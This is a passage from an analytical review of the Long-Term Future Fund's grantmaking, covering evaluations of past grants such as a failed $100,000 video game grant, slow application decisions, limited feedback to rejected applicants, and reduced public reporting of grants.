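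| Outcome | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40% and found it a little disappointing, although he thought it might be about right for a fund that deliberately took risks. His own figures are somewhat higher, with projects that met or exceeded expectations making up 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. The share of grants would stay at 48% if the six he could find little about all failed, and would rise to 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

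The review has other limits. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April 2019 round, suggested the review, and Sempere did not say whether he had received an LTFF grant. Because a harsh or mistaken verdict could hurt a private individual, he published only two of his assessments and shared the rest with some of the managers. Readers therefore cannot check most of his ratings.

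One of the two published cases was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. A commenter in 2019 had dismissed the videos as unsuccessful. Their average audience was about 20,000 when the fund made the grant, and the nine videos released over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this above expectations but noted that it matters only if the videos lead people to do research, donate or change something else. The other case was a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. Its organiser says that the grant kept it open until 2020 and that it supported itself after that. The fund hoped its projects would become self-supporting in this way.

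Sempere also found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do did significantly better. This is awkward for a fund that prided itself on finding people early, but it is consistent with the fund's case, which allows for many newcomers to fail as long as a few do extremely well. Sempere's categories can't show whether a few did, because they compare each project with its own aims. A modest workshop that went better than planned and a discovery that transformed the field would both count as more successful than expected.

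### The video game

A later grant attracted attention because it seemed to have produced nothing. In July 2022 the LTFF gave the company Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Nicolae reported in *Review of Past Grants* (2024) that there was no trace of the game online almost two years later. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it.

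Nicolae also doubted that a finished game would have been worth the money, since Miles had explained the problem clearly in videos in 2017. The same sum could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations. Nicolae claimed to have found many other grants to digital creators, people changing careers and researchers who had published nothing that were as bad or worse, but did not list them, so readers can't tell from the post how common such failures were.

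The manager who was the grant's main evaluator replied that it was "bad in-retrospect" and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He had approved it when the movement had unusually large amounts of money, partly from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and good projects were hard to find. He argued that most early software ventures produce nothing, and that at market salaries $100,000 pays for only two to five months of an engineer's time. He also told readers who wanted analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's not to donate to the LTFF.

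This defence is partly reasonable, because the LTFF's donors had given the money for other purposes and the fund could not have spent it on cataract operations. A donor choosing between funds can still fairly make the comparison. But risk explains only some of the failure. One commenter pointed out that a company paid to make a game should nearly always produce something, even though nobody can predict whether the game will find an audience or change anyone's mind. If many creators had delivered almost nothing, the fund's vetting would be to blame as well as bad luck.

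*Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, offered some evidence of what a finished game might have done. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. Neither the evaluator nor a sceptical commenter had survey data. The commenter knew of nobody who had taken up AI safety because of the game. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered ideas about safety through it, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000.

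Someone else from the fund said that grantees sent progress reports every six months and that their agreements often allowed the fund to reclaim money if progress was unsatisfactory. The fund was reluctant to do so unless both sides had agreed in advance on what counted as satisfactory progress, and it believed that this grantee had put in the promised hours. It had not paid the grant in stages. Doing so might have helped here, but agreeing on the criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application. That seems a fair reason not to use stages for a $10,000 grant. It is less persuasive for a $100,000 grant, more than twice the fund's average, to a project with obvious intermediate steps such as a playable prototype.

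### Later evaluations

The same representative agreed that the fund should publish more about how its grants had turned out, and thought this should be a priority for the following six months. The fund had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results. One commenter suggested spending 2% of the fund's grant money on an outside evaluator, or about $60,000 for three years of grants at $1 million a year. At the 2022 level of about $10 million a year, 2% would have been $200,000 a year. A cheaper proposal was to send every grantee a form that quoted their original aims and asked how far they had met them, then audit a random sample of the answers.

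The most favourable outside assessment was *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) by Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give. Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund and allocated it half the budget of a new fund for catastrophic risks. It found that the LTFF had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money, and it knew of no clearly better option. It also wanted the managers to make significant improvements in how they recorded their reasons. It acknowledged conflicts of interest and limited access to information. Its main findings were about how the fund chose its grants, so the endorsement adds little to what Sempere found about results. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed a new evaluation of the LTFF among the organisation's next priorities.

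The fund itself seldom named its successes. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal saw no particular reason to think the quality of grants had declined, and referred readers to the payout reports and the grants database for information on the fund's impact. These sources mostly record what the fund paid for and why. Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, highlighted some grants, but chose them because they were interesting and showed the range of the fund's work. One was $40,680 in university tuition for Gabriel Mukobi's research on technical tools for AI governance.

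Renewals probably best show which grants the managers thought had gone well, since the fund required strong progress before it would pay someone again. In 2020, Gleave gave two examples of renewals, Miles and Joe Collman, whom the fund had first supported in November 2019. Miles is also the clearest success in Sempere's review, and a commenter in the 2024 discussion knew of people who had gone into AI safety because of his videos. But he already had an audience when he applied in 2019, so his success is better evidence for funding people with some track record than people with none.

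## Slow decisions, little feedback and fewer public reports

The LTFF rarely followed up on old grants because its managers were struggling to keep up with new applications. They worked part-time, and advising rejected applicants or explaining grants to donors left them less time for decisions. From 2021 the fund usually put decisions first and cut back on feedback and public reports, but some applicants still waited much longer than the fund had told them to expect.

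### Where applications waited

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, worth about $9.1 million. Bergal published these figures in 2023, when stepping down as chair, and accepted a fair share of the blame for the fund's failure to stay fast and reliable as it grew. Applications roughly quadrupled between the two periods, but grants increased almost eightfold because the fund accepted 30% of applications instead of 16%. Accepted applications probably take more work than rejected ones, so the workload may have grown faster than the number of applications.

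Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee, Parikh. If Habryka was right that the LTFF ran on the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff, the fund had around 3,000 staff hours a year, or less than three and a half hours per application. In 2019, Habryka had thought that checking a stranger properly took much longer than that.

In the full procedure, the fund assigned each application to a manager, who questioned the applicant and checked references. Other managers then voted, the chair reviewed the evaluation, outside advisers looked at it, and the chair gave the applicant a decision, subject to a legal check. By September 2023, most applications skipped the vote. One manager evaluated them and the chair checked the result, as Habryka explained in a public question session that month. This saved the other managers' time, but nearly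 every application now had to wait for the chair, Bergal. Bergal, whose main employer was Open Philanthropy, had agreed with it on how much time to give the fund, and did not work substantially more as the queue grew.

Turnover added to the problem. Five managers left between 2020 and 2023, and Bergal had to spend more time on applications handled by newer managers.

Bergal's own main reform, moving the fund to rolling applications after becoming chair in 2021, also contributed. The fund used to hold three rounds a year, so managers could plan around a short busy period. Under the new system, they had to track a separate deadline for each applicant. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)* also invited requests for as little as $1,000, a tenth of the 2019 minimum. According to Bergal, the fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and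 90 in early 2023. Bergal still thought the change had been worth it, because the fund could consider good projects that other funders were closed to.

FTX, whose charitable fund had supported similar work, collapsed in November 2022. More people then applied to the LTFF, and each decision became harder because less money was available. The aftermath also took up nearly all of one manager's time.

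The shortage of money also caused delays. In 2023 the fund put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made, while it waited to see how much it could raise. A commenter under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know about the hold. Another applicant had heard nothing for four months, despite emailing twice. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails.

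### How long applicants waited

Bergal reported that applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 waited a median of 29 days for an answer and a mean of 54 days. A gap this large usually occurs because a few applicants waited extremely long.

But Bergal's two figures cover different periods, since the mean includes every application in the fund's history. Under the old rounds, early applicants had to wait for the deadline and then for the review, which could have raised the mean even if managers never forgot an application. The gap between the figures is therefore weak evidence by itself. Bergal did confirm that a small number of applicants had waited a very long time and that the mean was very unstable, which a few extreme cases would cause.

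In September 2023 the fund still promised on its website to answer applicants within eight weeks, and typically within four. Ryan Carey, a commenter in the question session, said the fund was malfunctioning severely. The average response time included easy decisions, he noted, so difficult ones presumably took longer, and applicants sometimes had to send several emails after the deadline to get an update. Zhang largely accepted this. He said managers already received automatic reminders, but once they had missed one deadline, they found it easier to miss the next.

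Parikh thought Carey's criticism was unfair because other funders in the field drew similar complaints and the LTFF had assessed more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with mostly part-time staff. A commenter with long experience of charity fundraising guessed that 80% of foundations take longer than two months. Habryka added that the fund would have been doing very well if its volume had not grown about fivefold in one or two years. Someone replied that a surge lasting that long was no longer a temporary shock and the fund should have adapted.

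These comparisons are a reasonable defence of the fund's speed, but they don't excuse the promise on its website. Applicants can plan around a slow foundation if it gives them an accurate date. JJ Hepburn, who had received LTFF money for the organisation AI Safety Support, thought certainty mattered more than speed, and that it was worse to expect an answer in 30 days and get it in 35 than to expect it in 90 and get it in 85. Even publishing an average might not help, since an applicant who has waited five days longer than the average still can't tell whether to send a reminder. Hepburn lost sleep over one pending application and eventually closed the organisation, partly to avoid ever having to apply again. Others told Hepburn that they had received grants but found the process so unpleasant that they did not reapply.

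An EA Funds representative gave more favourable figures in a later discussion. For people who had applied in the previous 90 days, the mean response time was 25 days and the median was 20. Applicants who filled in an anonymous feedback form rated the process 4.67 out of 5 on average. They rated communication with evaluators 4.7, processing time 4.58 and evaluation time 4.3.

The response times covered all of EA Funds, and the representative did not break down the satisfaction scores by fund, so neither can be taken as a measure of the LTFF. The representative also did not know what share of applicants had filled in the form, and people who gave up in frustration may have been less likely to do so.

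The response times also left out the people who were complaining, because the sample covered only applications from the last 90 days, and none of those applicants could have waited longer than that. The representative had found that counting only resolved or only open applications changed the figures by up to 10 days and considered this small, but 10 days is half of a 20-day median. A commenter suggested that it would be better to take applications at least three months old, state how many were still unanswered, and publish several percentiles, including the 95th. The representative thought this reasonable and planned to add some statistics to the website, but did not commit to it.

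According to the same discussion, the LTFF then had more than 100 applications waiting, which allows a rough check. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, counted 825 applications over 11 months, or 75 a month. If the fund was receiving and deciding applications at about that rate, the average one took at least 40 days, which is less than 54 days but considerably more than 25.

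### Full-time staff, junior staff or rounds

As remedies, Bergal suggested hiring more managers, appointing a full-time chair, letting other senior managers check evaluations, or changing the system more radically, perhaps by returning to rounds. Hiring was difficult because people qualified to judge AI safety research usually preferred to do the research themselves, and Bergal wasn't convinced they should take time away from it.

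A former fund manager thought the LTFF should look for people with more time and less expertise. In their experience, overstretched managers relied on their own contacts and other people's impressions, so they were much more likely to fund applicants they already knew. They also struggled to assess ambitious new organisations, which took longer to check than individuals. If this is right, the delays and the complaints about favouritism had a common cause, and more staff time would have helped with both.

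Bergal had found that less capable evaluators could make the queue longer. They sometimes rejected excellent projects or missed serious problems, and Bergal often could not tell this from their summaries, so she had to read the whole application. One commenter proposed training junior staff to recognise risks, so that a senior manager would only need to check the grants they rated as risky. This depends on junior staff noticing the kind of serious problem that Bergal had seen evaluators miss. Someone from SoGive, another grantmaker, reported good results from having junior staff attend calls with applicants and write up notes, though SoGive had only about 26 applicants. EA Funds had also had a good experience with assistant managers at the LTFF's sister fund for infrastructure.

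Commenters asked why other funders found part-time grantmakers so easily. Bergal replied that those funders gave people a budget to spend on whatever excited them, when they had time, while LTFF managers had to respond to whoever applied. The LTFF could have adopted this model, but Bergal expected that the fund would then miss good projects from its application form.

The main argument for rounds was predictability. Hepburn wanted a fixed deadline for applicants and an easily achievable one for decisions. The fund would then know its budget and full list of applicants, and would have no reason to delay a good application in case a better one arrived later. A defender of rolling applications replied that some of the fund's most valuable grants needed a very quick answer, and that some applications took much longer to assess than others. In a round, the easy ones would wait unnecessarily, and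 the fund might have to reject the difficult ones for lack of time. Hepburn accepted this trade-off but thought separate funds should serve the two kinds of applicant.

Lightspeed Grants, a funding round run by Habryka's organisation, had combined the two approaches. Applicants heard within two weeks whether they would get a fast preliminary grant, and the main decisions came at or shortly after an announced date. Hepburn thought its communication was much better than the LTFF's. Lightspeed distributed about $10 million, and its organiser estimated that running it again would cost around $500,000 a year. That is about 5% of the money distributed, which seems a modest price for reliable answers, but the organisers had trouble finding a funder to cover it.

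In September 2023 Bergal thought the LTFF should go back to grant rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, especially a full-time chair, within a few months. By the following spring Parikh was chair but already had EA Funds to run. In December 2024 the fund announced a trial return to rounds (*Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*). It set a deadline of 15 February, promised answers by 31 March and expected to pay most grants by the end of April. This was close to what Hepburn had asked for. But a commenter noticed that the application page ruled out grants ending after 31 August 2025, which excluded anyone who needed a full year's salary.

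The merger with CEA soon made timing less predictable again. *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* announced in advance that EA Funds would hold requests received after 9 May 2025 until at least 1 August. Someone who applied on 10 May would therefore wait nearly 12 weeks for processing to begin.

When the LTFF closed, Parikh argued in EA Funds' closing announcement that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop good judgement, because full-time grantmakers had too little contact with the work they funded and found it hard to build conviction in promising but unfashionable ideas. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. Parikh still recognised that a fund making many small grants needs dedicated staff. The two views are compatible, since a full-time employee could assign applications, contact references and answer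 emails while part-time specialists made the difficult judgements. At the LTFF, the specialists did most of this administrative work too.

When the Transformative AI Fund launched, it kept accepting applications on a rolling basis and was hiring a second full-time grantmaker. EA Funds would not promise a response time until it was sure it could meet one, and warned that responses would be slower in the first few months. It said it would publish actual response times in a future quarterly report, with the first report due by the end of the year.

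### What rejected applicants learned

The Long-Term Future Fund was unusually open with applicants in 2019. Habryka believed that funders in the movement gave too little feedback, and in the fund's April announcement he tried to explain his real reasons and doubts. He offered to comment publicly on applicants' proposals if they asked under the post, and planned to give about seven others detailed private feedback.

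The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received one of the longest replies, in the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). Habryka praised the institute's paper on the probability of nuclear war but wrote that he did not understand whom the institute was trying to reach, and suspected it was writing mainly for policymakers. Its representative answered that the audience also included researchers and the effective altruism community, and that the institute would have said so in its application if it had known the question mattered. Habryka saw the exchange as useful preparation for the next round.

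He also mentioned that he had already supported the application, so addressing his colleagues' doubts would have mattered more than addressing his own. His answer to the institute was thoughtful, but useful feedback would have needed to include the views of those who opposed the grant, which would have taken even more time.

Another applicant, Jeffrey Ladish, had proposed studying how civilisation might recover from collapse. Habryka sent him a list of questions whose answers would change Habryka's mind. Ladish later spent a couple of months on the subject, concluded that only states had the resources to make much difference, and moved on to other work. It isn't clear how much the feedback influenced him, but his answers to the questions gave other people interested in the topic something to build on.

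There was soon too little time to fulfil the offer. An applicant who had requested $12,375 to build a database of people working on existential risk asked why the fund had rejected the request. Habryka replied three times that an answer was coming. One reply said he expected it to take a few days, another apologised for long delays, and a third said he planned to post it alongside the next round's grants.

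By 2021 the fund had stopped offering feedback to every applicant. A fund representative said that requests had overwhelmed the managers, who now gave feedback only on applications where they wanted to. In 2023 Zhang listed eight things he considered more important than giving applicants more detailed reasons, including finding a new chair, deciding faster, communicating better with the public and giving feedback to the most promising applicants. He would have liked to do more if the fund had about three times as many grantmakers. He had once written fairly elaborate feedback, but someone talked him out of sending it, for reasons he later thought were probably good.

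The fund turned down about 615 applications in the year to March 2023. Spending half an hour on feedback for each would have taken roughly 310 hours, or about a tenth of its staff time. Handling replies and disputes would have taken more. Managers also sometimes could not reveal what a reference had told them in confidence.

The lack of feedback also did harm, including to people who never applied. Hepburn described a project that a funder rejects because a better version might come along. Someone planning that better version hears about the rejection, assumes that funders dislike the whole idea, and gives up. A standard sentence telling applicants whether the topic was outside the fund's priorities, the plan was too weak or the money had run out could prevent this. It would have taken managers a minute or two per application, and it is hard to see why the fund could not have done this in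 most cases.

### What donors could see

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had begun to run short of time to explain grants publicly before the fund grew rapidly. In November 2019 they published only brief reasons for the fund's 15 grants, which totaled $471,000, because they had been busy with other commitments. Habryka planned to add more detail within a few weeks, then hoped to find time for it in February.

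Two later changes, made for different reasons, reduced what donors could learn. The first came in November 2021, when Bergal and Vollmer (2021) announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that applicants could ask EA Funds not to report their grants publicly. They did not want to discourage applicants who had good reasons to avoid publicity. They said that asking for privacy would very rarely affect the decision for individuals and new organisations, but might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances.

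To save time, Bergal also stopped requiring detailed payout reports, and EA Funds moved to an online database of grants. *EA Funds has a public grants database* described the old reports as excellent but time-consuming. The database gives the recipient, the amount and a short project summary, but not the managers' reasoning. Bergal had hoped that individual managers would keep publishing their reasons voluntarily, but later realised that they would never do so without active encouragement.

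Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants publicly, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Their grants were worth $1.41 million, or 11% of the $13 million that the fund recommended. In the next 11 months, according to Zhang, 13 grantees who received about $530,000 had no public report, and another 25 who received about $790,000 were reported anonymously. Together, these 38 grantees accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the money, depending on whether the total counts grants recommended or grants paid.

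Private grants drew most of the objections. Some donors said these grants made them less likely to give through EA Funds. After FTX collapsed, one person asked whether the fund could now see why people hesitated to support grants they could not inspect. Another suggested letting donors fund only publicly reported projects. An EA Funds representative replied that this would change little because private grants were a small share of the total and the fund could pay for them with donations from the few large donors who supplied most of its money. That is probably correct, but it doesn't address the worry that nobody outside the fund could check those grants for favouritism or waste.

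Bergal described a choice between helping the community learn and making more good grants, and preferred the latter. A commenter pointed out that reports also help raise money, and that a grant hidden from the public was also hidden from the LTFF's donors, which was not true of Open Philanthropy. This objection was stronger by 2023, when the fund was asking the public for money to replace funding it had lost.

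The loss of written reasons probably mattered more than the private grants, because it affected far more of the money. A donor could see in the database that the fund had paid for a project, but not whether the managers had good reasons to. The fund resumed payout reports in 2023, and Zhang and several colleagues explained a selection of grants in the following year's report. That report covered the period to March 2024 and appears to have been the last full one before the fund closed.

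In 2021 a donor proposed a compromise: the fund would publish the total spent on each kind of private grant, such as support for individuals' mental health, without naming anyone. A representative liked the idea. The Transformative AI Fund now plans to do something similar. It will leave private grants out of its database but include them in the totals in its quarterly reports, alongside written explanations of representative grants.
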